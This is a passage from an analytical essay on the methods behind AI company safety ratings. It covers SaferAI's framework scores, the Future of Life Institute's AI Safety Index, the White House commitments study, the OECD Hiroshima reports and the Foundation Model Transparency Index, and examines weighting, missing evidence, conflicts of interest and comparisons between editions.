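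Comparing companies within one country avoids much of this problem. The same national laws apply to Z.ai and DeepSeek, but Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and DeepSeek 0.47, on a scale that goes up to 4.3. To compare companies in different countries, researchers could record next to each indicator whether the law requires the practice and whether the company must report it to a regulator.

### Alternatives to zero

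Coders can replace the single zero with separate codes for "contradicted", "no evidence" and "not applicable". "Contradicted" requires evidence that the company does not do what the indicator measures, such as a bug bounty whose rules exclude AI systems. "Not applicable" removes the indicator from the company's total, which is fairer than giving the company an unearned point or a zero.

Researchers can then report a range. Suppose 30 indicators apply to a company. Evidence shows that it meets 16 and fails four, and there is no evidence on the other ten. Its score is 16 out of 30, or 53%, if it meets none of those ten, and 26 out of 30, or 87%, if it meets all of them. The gap is 33 percentage points because a third of the indicators have no evidence.

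Researchers can also drop the unknown indicators, which gives 16 out of 20, or 80%. This assumes that the company's private practices are as good as its public ones, which is probably too generous, since companies choose what to publish. It can also lower a company's score for disclosing more. If the company disclosed five of the ten unknown practices, three good and two bad, its score would fall from 80% to 76% (19 out of 25). If researchers counted unknowns as zeros, the same disclosure would raise its score from 53% to 63%.

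The best practical argument for zeros is probably that a company can never lower its score by publishing more. Ranges can preserve most of this incentive to publish if researchers rank companies by the lower figure and print the upper one beside it. In the example, the range would narrow to between 63% and 80%.

The reasons published with the White House study are enough to calculate such ranges for real companies. In the table, a zero counts as unknown if the researchers found nothing relevant, and as a failure if they found something that fell short. The table keeps the default points for watermarking.

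| Company | Shown | Something found, but not enough | Nothing found | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | 4 | 2 | 80–87% |
| Google | 23 | 4 | 3 | 77–87% |
| Cohere | 13 | 11 | 6 | 43–63% |
| Apple | 4 | 12 | 14 | 13–60% |

Anthropic ranks above Apple even if Apple does all 14 of the things about which the researchers found nothing. But either Anthropic or Google could rank higher than the other, and Apple might rank above Cohere, despite a published score 30 points lower. These ranges are still too narrow, because some companies whose documents fell short do more than they describe, as may be true of Cohere's access controls.

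For weight security, nearly every zero could reasonably count as unknown. Excluding Palantir, the average would then lie between 18% and almost 100%. That range is too wide for ranking companies, but it shows that readers cannot determine from public documents how well these companies protect their weights.

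## Turning codes into scores and rankings

Once researchers have coded every company on every indicator, they choose a scale, weight the indicators, pick a rule for combining the results, and decide what a good score would be. SaferAI's assessment, which uses fixed weights, and the AI Safety Index, which uses expert grades, take nearly opposite approaches.

### SaferAI's weighted criteria

Stelling and colleagues give a framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each of their 65 criteria. A framework gets 10% if it barely acknowledges a practice and 50% if it covers the practice moderately well but leaves important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

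The criteria fall under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Each dimension has its own weighted parts. Anthropic's score for risk identification, for example, combines known risks (37.5%, with a weight of 0.4), the search for unknown risks (0%, with a weight of 0.2) and models of how risks could lead to harm (28.5%, with a weight of 0.4):

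(0.4 × 37.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 28.5) = 26.4

Stelling and colleagues publish this as 26%. Results for some of the twelve companies are below, in percent.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
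| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

Because the weights multiply at each level, some criteria count far more than others. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25% (25% × 65% × 20%), so a company that went from half marks to full marks on it would gain only 1.6 points. A commitment not to interfere with evaluation findings is worth about 0.2%, so all twelve companies lost only about 0.2 points by scoring zero on it.

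Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of what matters for managing risk. Someone who thinks the promise to stop is the main point of a safety framework would weight that promise at much more than 3.25%. Since the weights and scores are public, that person can recalculate the ranking with different weights.

One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This procedure catches mistakes, but it can't produce an agreement rate like the one used for the White House study, because no two people scored the same criteria independently.

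Scores for governance run from 7% to 49%, while those for risk identification run only from 7% to 32%. A dimension with a wider spread separates companies more, so governance affects the ranking more than its 25% weight suggests. The wider spread may reflect real differences between companies, or the person who scored governance may have used more of the scale.

#### An ideal standard and a peer standard

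A score of 100% represents practices that older high-risk industries took decades to develop, and Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational. The median of 18% is therefore relative to an ideal and isn't comparable to 18% in a school exam, where the teacher expects some pupils to get nearly everything right.

The "peer ceiling" is a more practical standard. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. A company that copied the best clause for each criterion would therefore score 54%, three times the median. Anthropic's score is 63% of this ceiling, and Cohere's is 15%.

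The ceiling is good evidence against the excuse that nobody could write a better framework yet, since some company has already written each part of it. But no company has combined all the parts, and the ceiling depends on how finely the researchers divided the material. It would be only 37.5% if they took the best company's score on each of the four dimensions instead of each of the 65 criteria. Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select scores that were slightly too high, and doing this for all 65 criteria inflates the total.

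Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The 54% is probably best read as an upper estimate of what a company could write today, and it gives little information about what a company could do in practice.

### The AI Safety Index's expert grades

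The Future of Life Institute sorts its 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator. Reviewers grade only the domains that suit their expertise. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain and gives each company a single letter grade for it, deciding how much each indicator matters rather than scoring indicators separately. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them to get each company's score for the domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

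In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest domain, where the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies got an F.

The six domains count equally, although they contain between four and ten indicators each. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one in existential safety would be worth about 4.2% of the overall score and each one in information sharing about 1.7%. But reviewers can weight them differently, so nobody outside the panel knows the real weights.

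Letting experts decide has the advantage that they can respond to new events. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. Some reviewers thought passing them showed little more than "basic functionality" and focused on lawsuits and deaths instead. A formula written before those events might have let good test results outweigh them.

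Readers can't trace the institute's grades back to their causes, though they can find the criterion responsible for a difference in SaferAI's scores. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about a company and still give it a B and a D because they care about different things. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but no individual grades, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed or test how other weights would change the results.

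#### Grade boundaries

Converting scores to letter grades makes some tiny differences look important. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. The main text of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the results table and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary both give it a C, which fits the grade boundaries. Rounding to the nearest grade would make OpenAI's score a C+, but it would also turn Anthropic's 2.66 into a B-.

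One reviewer could have raised OpenAI's overall grade to a C+ by grading it a full letter higher in a single domain. Even if all seven reviewers had graded that domain, the change would have added 1/7 of a point to the domain score and 1/42, or 0.024, to the overall score, which is enough to reach the higher grade.

Letter grades can also hide the differences that decide a ranking. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba overall, 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba got a better grade in governance (a D- to an F) and the same grade in five other domains. The institute averages the numbers behind the letters, so Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in at least one other domain. A gap of 0.01 is too small to support any claim about which company is safer.

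### When different weights change the order

SaferAI's published figures make it easy to test how much a ranking depends on the weights. With four equal dimensions, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point. If risk identification counts twice, the order reverses:

- Anthropic: (2 × 26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 5 = 32.6%
- OpenAI: (2 × 32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 5 = 33.0%

Raising the weight of risk identification from 25% to about 36% ties OpenAI with Anthropic, and raising it further puts OpenAI first. Doubling the weight of risk analysis also puts OpenAI first, while doubling that of treatment or governance extends Anthropic's lead. Anthropic ranks first mainly because it scores 14 points higher on governance. Readers who consider governance the best protection against commercial pressure have a reason to accept that ranking, but those who think a company must first identify its risks could reasonably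 prefer OpenAI's framework.

Averaging also matters because it lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. That is fine for many purposes but questionable for safety, since excellent governance may not help if a company never looks for the danger that eventually causes harm. Ranking companies by their weakest dimension would put OpenAI (28%) ahead of Anthropic (21%).

Some results are the same under any weighting. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere on all four dimensions, so it always ranks above them. Researchers could publish such comparisons next to a ranking to show which results depend on the weights they chose.

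In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain. The report says OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but both have a C+ there, so the difference is small. Anthropic would lose first place only if risk assessment had nearly all the weight in the overall score.

Even when researchers weight everything equally, they have to decide which things to weight, and that choice can change the ranking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives equal weight to each of its 30 indicators, which puts Google (77%) above Microsoft (73%). Averaging the study's scores for the eight commitments instead puts Microsoft (74%) above Google (72%).

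The two methods differ because the commitments have different numbers of indicators. Public reporting has seven and makes up 23% of the first total, while rewards for reporting flaws have two and make up 7%. In the second total, each commitment counts for 12.5%. Microsoft got both points for rewards and Google only one, so Microsoft gains when that commitment counts for more. Neither method is obviously right, because the first gives a commitment more weight if the researchers could divide its text into more parts, and the second treats a narrow promise about bug bounties as equal to a broad one about public reporting.

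An indicator that every company passes or every company fails doesn't affect the ranking, but it still affects the scores. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and another for reporting their models' capabilities. These two points make up half of Apple's total of four.

### Points for indicators that do not apply

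Giving automatic points to only some companies can change the ranking as well as the scores. In the White House study, the main example is the four watermarking points that companies get automatically if they make no image or sound models.

Automatic points raise low scores more than high ones. Removing the four watermarking indicators lowers Anthropic's score from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%), a loss of about three percentage points. Cohere's score falls from 13 out of 30 (43%) to 9 out of 26 (35%), a loss of nearly nine.

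When an indicator doesn't apply to some companies, researchers can leave it out for those companies only or for every company.

| Company | Automatic points, as published | Removed where they don't apply | Removed for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Cohere | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Adobe | 37% | 37% | 27% |

Cohere ranks above Adobe in the published scores and the last column, but below it in the middle column. Adobe makes image models and earned its four points by marking their output. In the middle column, Adobe gets credit for doing well on a criterion that did not apply to Cohere. The last column leaves that criterion out.

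The middle column is a better measure of how fully a company kept the promises that applied to it, while the last column is better for comparing how much two companies did on the promises they shared. The published column is not well suited to either purpose, though it has the practical advantage that every company's score is out of 30.

Whichever method researchers choose, they should decide which indicators apply before looking at the evidence, so that they are less tempted to make exceptions for companies whose scores look odd.

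### Why two indices disagree

Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- Scope: the agencies rate different things. One includes lobbying, for example, and another leaves it out.
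- Measurement: they rate the same thing using different evidence or standards. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each thing matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company in particular categories.

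The same percentages may not hold for AI indices. SaferAI's assessment and the AI Safety Index have only five companies in common, too few for a similar calculation. The three categories can still help explain why Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment (21% to 20%) but lower on AI Lab Watch (5% to 20%).

Scope explains a lot of this, because AI Lab Watch looked beyond the frameworks. The AI Safety Index also has a broad scope and scores Google DeepMind (2.01) well above Meta (1.32).

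Scope can't be the whole explanation, though. The safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators, so the two projects assess nearly the same things there. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain.

Different weights could explain a small reversal in ranking. If SaferAI counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.8% to 21.0%. But even if treatment were the only dimension, the lead would be 27% to 20%, so changing the weights alone is unlikely to produce a full letter grade's difference from SaferAI's scores.

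Measurement is therefore the most likely source of the remaining difference. Stelling and colleagues reward explicit promises, and they marked Google DeepMind down for saying that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". An expert reading the same framework might care less about the wording and more about whether the plan makes technical sense. The institute also gives every reviewer the evidence for all six domains, so a reviewer who has just read about Google DeepMind's safety research may judge its framework more charitably.

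By July 2026 the gap in this domain had narrowed to a C against a C-. Meta had published a new framework in the meantime, so the later grades aren't based on the same document that Stelling and colleagues scored. Differences in scoring dates are a fourth source of disagreement, and they matter because companies revise their policies so often.

The indices agree more than this example suggests. Of the ten possible pairs among the five companies that both cover, SaferAI and the July 2026 index order nine the same way and differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind. Either project will give readers a similar answer about which companies have the more developed policies, but a reader choosing between two companies with close scores should look at the evidence instead.

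### How independent the assessors are

Agreement between indices is more convincing when the assessors worked separately. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI's latest ratings resembled those of its own index, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But for its July 2026 index, the institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. If SaferAI overlooked a clause in a framework, the institute's reviewers might never have seen it.

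The institute's own reviewers did all the grading, so they could still judge the evidence differently, as they did with Meta and Google DeepMind. The overlap also directly affects only one of the six domains. Sharing evidence saves a lot of work, and SaferAI has expertise in the subject, but readers shouldn't count the two results for safety frameworks as separate confirmations. In another domain, the institute builds on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, so agreement with that scorecard deserves some of the same caution.

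SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then gave that framework the third-highest score. Stelling and colleagues disclose this twice and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

Fair scoring wouldn't completely remove the problem. An adviser who believes in a set of criteria will recommend practices that meet them, so the resulting framework will score well even if the scorer is strict. For example, G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee, while no other company got more than 25%. The committee may be excellent, but a high score from SaferAI is weaker evidence for G42 than it would be for a company that SaferAI hadn't helped.

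The effect on the whole study is small. Without G42, the median of the other eleven companies would still be 18%. The committee adds about one point to the peer ceiling, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still be first and second. Asking someone outside SaferAI to score G42 would have been a simple way to address the remaining effect.

#### Rewarding agreement with the assessor

The AI Safety Index includes two indicators that arguably measure a company's relationship with campaigners more than its safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

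There is a case for counting survey responses under information sharing, because they give the public more information. The case for counting the statement is weaker. The institute argues that endorsing it publicly commits a company to restraint, but a company could take great care with its models and still oppose a ban, perhaps because it doubts that governments could enforce one. The indicator rewards a position on policy, which is more of a concern because the publisher is itself a campaign group.

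These two indicators could have decided fifth place. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither. Both companies got a D for information sharing, so their scores in that domain differed by less than 0.3, which changes the overall score by less than 0.05. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so even a small difference could have mattered. The institute doesn't publish how much weight the reviewers gave the two indicators, so readers can't tell whether they changed the ranking. The institute could show this by reporting each company's score with and without them.

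The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include machine learning professors, governance researchers and the president of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Independence from the companies is valuable, but it doesn't make reviewers neutral on every question, and one indicator covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. Averaging the grades limits the influence of any one reviewer but does much less to offset views that most of the panel share.

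SaferAI's safeguards are therefore better for checking a particular score, and the institute's are better for keeping one person's judgement from deciding the result. A project could use both by having several people score each criterion independently, then publishing the weights and all the individual scores without the scorers' names.

### Comparing one edition with the next

Newspaper reports that a company has risen or fallen in an index can be misleading, because the companies, indicators and reviewers may change between editions. All three changed between the two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers. The July 2026 edition had nine companies, 37 indicators and seven reviewers, six of whom had served on the earlier panel.

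| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st to 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd to 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd to 3rd |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th to 5th |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |
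| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | | 9th |

Alibaba rose two places even though its score fell, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further. Ranks depend on what other companies do, so they are a poor measure of one company's progress.

Adding a company can change the average score even if the other companies' scores stay the same. The average fell from 1.56 to 1.27 between the two editions, but for the eight companies in both, it fell only to 1.39. The rest of the drop comes from adding Mistral.

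The institute added both of its new indicators, on serious incidents and on military uses of AI, to the current harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain dropped from a D+ to a D-, and reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Some of that drop may reflect conduct that the earlier edition didn't cover. Anthropic's grade in the domain improved even though reviewers criticised its military work, so the new indicators didn't lower every company's grade.

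The other five domains kept the same indicators, which makes them better for comparisons over time. Meta improved in four of them and got an F for existential safety in both editions. A more lenient panel is unlikely to explain the improvement, since most of Meta's rivals fell. Meta had published a fuller framework and reported more tests. It had also answered the institute's survey, which it hadn't done for the December edition, while xAI stopped answering. So part of Meta's rise and part of xAI's fall may reflect what the companies disclosed rather than how they manage risk.

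Changes in the panel are harder to detect. Suppose three reviewers give a company 3, 2 and 1 in a domain, for an average of 2. If the most generous reviewer leaves, the average falls to 1.5, even though the company and the remaining reviewers' opinions haven't changed. A large drop for many companies at once can be a sign of a change in the panel. In risk assessment, six of the eight companies got a lower grade in July than in December. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a B to a C+.

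A stricter panel is only one possible cause. The companies had released more capable models, and reviewers may have expected better tests for them. The evidence may also have become worse, since no company had run a trial measuring how much its latest flagship model helps people cause harm. Readers can't tell from the published grades which of these explanations apply.

Stelling and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping their criteria and weights fixed. When xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. They could then link each score change to a change in the text, including several places where the wording had weakened. But their scores aren't comparable with SaferAI's broader ratings from 2024.

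The institute could make its comparisons between editions more reliable without giving up expert judgement. It could publish a second average using only the reviewers who graded the same domain in both editions. It could also ask each new panel to grade a few evidence sheets from the previous edition, with the old grades hidden. If the new panel gave the old evidence lower grades, readers would know the standard had risen and could adjust for it.

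## Surveys and reports that companies fill in themselves

Published documents cover what companies chose to write about, so researchers who want to know something else have to ask. Asking can also establish whether a company that doesn't mention a practice lacks it, because companies rarely publish what they don't do but sometimes admit it when asked directly. But companies can refuse to answer a survey, misread a question or pick the answer that looks best, and readers usually can't tell which employee answered or whether the answer is true.

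### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute emailed its latest survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. The survey has 35 questions according to the index's main text, but the printed version has 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on external testing before release, three on the use of new models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute had asked companies not to include anything confidential, and it published the replies in full.

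One question was whether the company has a written policy that requires it to notify outside authorities if tests show that a model is too risky to deploy under the company's own framework. OpenAI chose "No policy", which the form explains as "there is no written requirement to notify any external body". This reply is more informative than OpenAI's documents, because a researcher who found no such rule in them could only have recorded "no evidence". Google DeepMind chose "Other" and pasted in a paragraph from its framework, in which it says it aims to share relevant information with governments in such cases. Readers could already find that paragraph, and Google DeepMind did not say whether it treats this as a requirement.

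OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished testing only after it had made its model broadly available to its staff. Readers wouldn't necessarily learn this from a list of testers in a model card. The timing matters because, as OpenAI says in its next answer, a model with strong hacking abilities could be dangerous inside the company too.

#### Four out of five, or four out of nine

Four of the five respondents said that independent organisations had tested their latest model for dangerous capabilities before release, and Z.ai said that none had. Four other companies didn't respond, so the share of all nine that used independent testers could be as low as 44% (4/9), if none of those four did, or as high as 89% (8/9), if all of them did. The survey therefore doesn't show that 80% of leading AI companies use independent testers. The respondents are also a poor guide to the other four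 companies, which include all three that failed the index. Public model cards could narrow the range.

The range also depends on what counts as "independent", which the form defines as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI named seven outside organisations that had tested GPT-5.5 or its safeguards. In a follow-up answer, it listed only three evaluators without financial ties: the American and British government institutes and METR, which had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. Google DeepMind pays its testers but says payment never depends on their conclusions. Meta's list begins with Scale AI, a data company, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions "a major acquisition of Scale AI by Meta" in the previous year.

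On a strict reading, OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly "yes", because both named the UK government's institute. Google DeepMind becomes a "no" if payment counts as a financial tie, and Meta is uncertain because it did not describe its other testers' ties. The range is then 2/9 to 7/9, or 22% to 78%. This reading may be too strict, since few organisations can afford to test models for free. But the follow-up question on ties, revised for this edition, was clearly worth asking, because all four answers would have looked much the same without it.

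#### Answers that look good

The institute also asked how far companies had put their safety frameworks into practice. OpenAI chose "in progress", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented". These answers don't show which company has done the most, because a modest policy is easier to implement in full than an ambitious one. Google DeepMind also limited its answer to the measures required by its policy "and the risks we have detected". The institute told companies that chose "substantially implemented" to state what was still missing and when they would finish it, but neither Anthropic nor Meta named anything.

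The evidence sheet on the Seoul commitments describes Google DeepMind's implementation as "in progress", so reviewers may not have noticed the company's claim. Either the institute doubted the company's answer or somebody forgot to update the sheet.

Z.ai ticked all five measures on a list of emergency preparations, including a live drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. OpenAI described its arrangements in prose instead of ticking the boxes, and Anthropic mostly supplied links. Counting ticks would put Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, far ahead of both. The institute lists Z.ai's incident response among its strengths, but also says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could at least ask for the date of the last drill and the job title of the person who ran it. A company could still lie, but it would be harder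 to give a false answer by accident, and employees who know better could point to a specific false statement.

#### Who answered, and about what

Each company received a link that employees could share with colleagues, so different people may have answered different sections. Because the published replies don't include respondents' names, readers can't tell whether an answer about security came from a security engineer or a press officer.

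Some answers read as if lawyers wrote them. One question listed several forms of retaliation against whistleblowers and asked which ones the company's policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI replied that, "notwithstanding the way this question is worded", its policy forbids retaliation and the law already counts dismissal and demotion as retaliation. The objection is fair, because a policy with one broad ban may protect employees as well as one with a long list, but a researcher who counted listed items would score it lower.

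The survey's section on external testing asked about each company's most capable public model but listed old ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead and said so. If they had not, readers might have matched the answers to the wrong models. The published table also mistakenly includes a reply about last-minute changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, under OpenAI's name. The same text appears under Google DeepMind. Sending each company a proof of its answers before publication would probably have caught this.

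#### Giving credit for taking part

The index's indicator for answering the survey gives companies a reason to reply, but records only whether they did. Google DeepMind and Z.ai stated that their whistleblowing policies had not changed since the previous year, which let them skip the rest of that section, nearly half of the survey. The index still records them as having responded, just like companies that answered in detail. Publishing the number of questions each company answered would be more informative, but it could encourage companies to submit answers with little content.

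The same number of companies can answer two surveys without being the same companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December edition, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered the next survey, but with Meta in place of xAI, so a change in the average answer between the two editions could come entirely from the change in respondents.

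### The Hiroshima reports

Unlike the institute's survey, the OECD's reporting framework was requested by governments, and nobody grades the answers. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that had committed to the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms. The deadline was 15 April 2025. The OECD analysed 25 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September.

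EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, which reproduces the announcement of that analysis, opens by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that 25 organisations said they were taking such steps. They volunteered to report and knew that the OECD would publish their answers, which nobody checked. The reports are still a useful record of what each organisation was willing to state in public, and outsiders can hold the organisations to those statements later.

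The reports are hard to compare because the respondents have so little in common. The first round included telecommunications companies, advisory firms, and research and educational institutions as well as AI developers. A question about how an organisation evaluates risk means something different to a company that trains a large model than to a consultancy that uses somebody else's. If one writes two pages and the other two lines, the difference may reflect their roles rather than how careful they are.

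Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, addresses part of this problem. The OECD now separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also made the form simpler and more structured, added material on AI agents, and tested the changes with organisations from seven countries. Organisations can now refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue, which should make it easier to see when two organisations use the same method. None of these changes adds a check on whether the answers are true.

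The OECD (2026) invites organisations to update their reports every year, so researchers may eventually be able to follow one company over time. Comparing one round with another will be harder, because many of the organisations that have pledged to use the new version are far smaller than the developers in the first round. If the average report becomes shorter or mentions severe risks less often, the most likely explanation will be that different organisations are reporting.

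The AI Safety Index counts Hiroshima reporting as an indicator and records "No Submission" for six of its nine companies. It notes that three of the six, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are not based in a G7 country. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* confirms that eligibility depends on where an organisation is based, so these three may not have refused to report. That explanation does not apply to Meta, xAI or Mistral, although Mistral has since pledged to report under the new version of the framework.

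### One index, three methods

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much a score can depend on whether researchers search for information or ask companies for it. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers collected their evidence differently each time, so these changes don't reliably show that companies became more open and then less so.

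| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of evidence | Researchers' search of public documents | Reports written by the companies | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

#### From 2023 to 2024

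For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on each indicator themselves, and 14 did. The researchers had worried that they were missing documents, and wanted clearer statements from the companies and less searching. They scored the first reports, discussed the scores with the companies, and then published the final reports.

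On average, the companies supplied information on 16.6 indicators that they had not previously made public. Subtracting 16.6 from the average score of 58 leaves about 41, a rough estimate of what the same companies would have scored on information that was already public. This assumes that every new disclosure earned a point, so the true figure could be higher. The estimate is only about four points above the 2023 average, a difference that could come from the different mix of companies, documents that the first search missed, or companies publishing more on their own.

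Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from the researchers asking companies for information. It was still a real gain in transparency, because the researchers published the new information for anyone to read. But it is poor evidence that companies became more open on their own initiative in the six months between editions.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest case. The researchers scored it on Jurassic-2 in both years, and its score rose from 25 to 75. They scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in both years, and its score rose by one point. The same change of method affected the two companies very differently, probably because AI21 Labs was willing to answer many more of the questions.

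Some of the new information was about things companies do not do. For instance, several told the researchers that they had used no human labour to create training data. A search of public documents would rarely find this, since few companies would think to publish it.

#### From 2024 to 2025

The fall in the third edition is even harder to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, none of which had sent a report.

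Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the new entrants, but not of the new questions. Among those that reported both times, Amazon lost two points, Google six, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Anthropic and Mistral, which stopped sending reports, lost five and 37. The large differences suggest that something besides stricter indicators lowered the scores, at least for Meta and Mistral. Without a common set of indicators, though, nobody can tell how much of Meta's 29-point drop came from the company becoming less open.

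Individual disclosures are better evidence of change than whole scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, and in 2025 it published none of these for its newer model. That is a step backwards however the researchers add up the points. They could have made whole scores comparable too by scoring a few companies on both the old and the new indicators in the year of the change. This would have taken more work, but readers could then have seen how much of the 17-point fall came from the new questions.

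#### Why companies that report score higher

The seven companies that sent reports in 2025 averaged about 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, since companies with little to show have less reason to volunteer. Of the ten companies the researchers contacted but did not score, two never replied and eight declined. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

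Selection can't explain the whole increase in scores. The researchers scored eight developers in both 2023 and 2024, before and after the change of method, and all eight improved, by an average of 19 points. A company that writes its own report knows what each indicator requires and can release a fact specifically to earn the point. It may also know of a document that outsiders would miss.

Researchers do miss documents. For the six companies without reports, the 2025 team searched by hand and also had an AI agent search. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed, while people found information that the agent had missed on eight. The team combined and checked both sets of findings. This should have reduced the disadvantage of not reporting, but both searches may have missed some of the same information.

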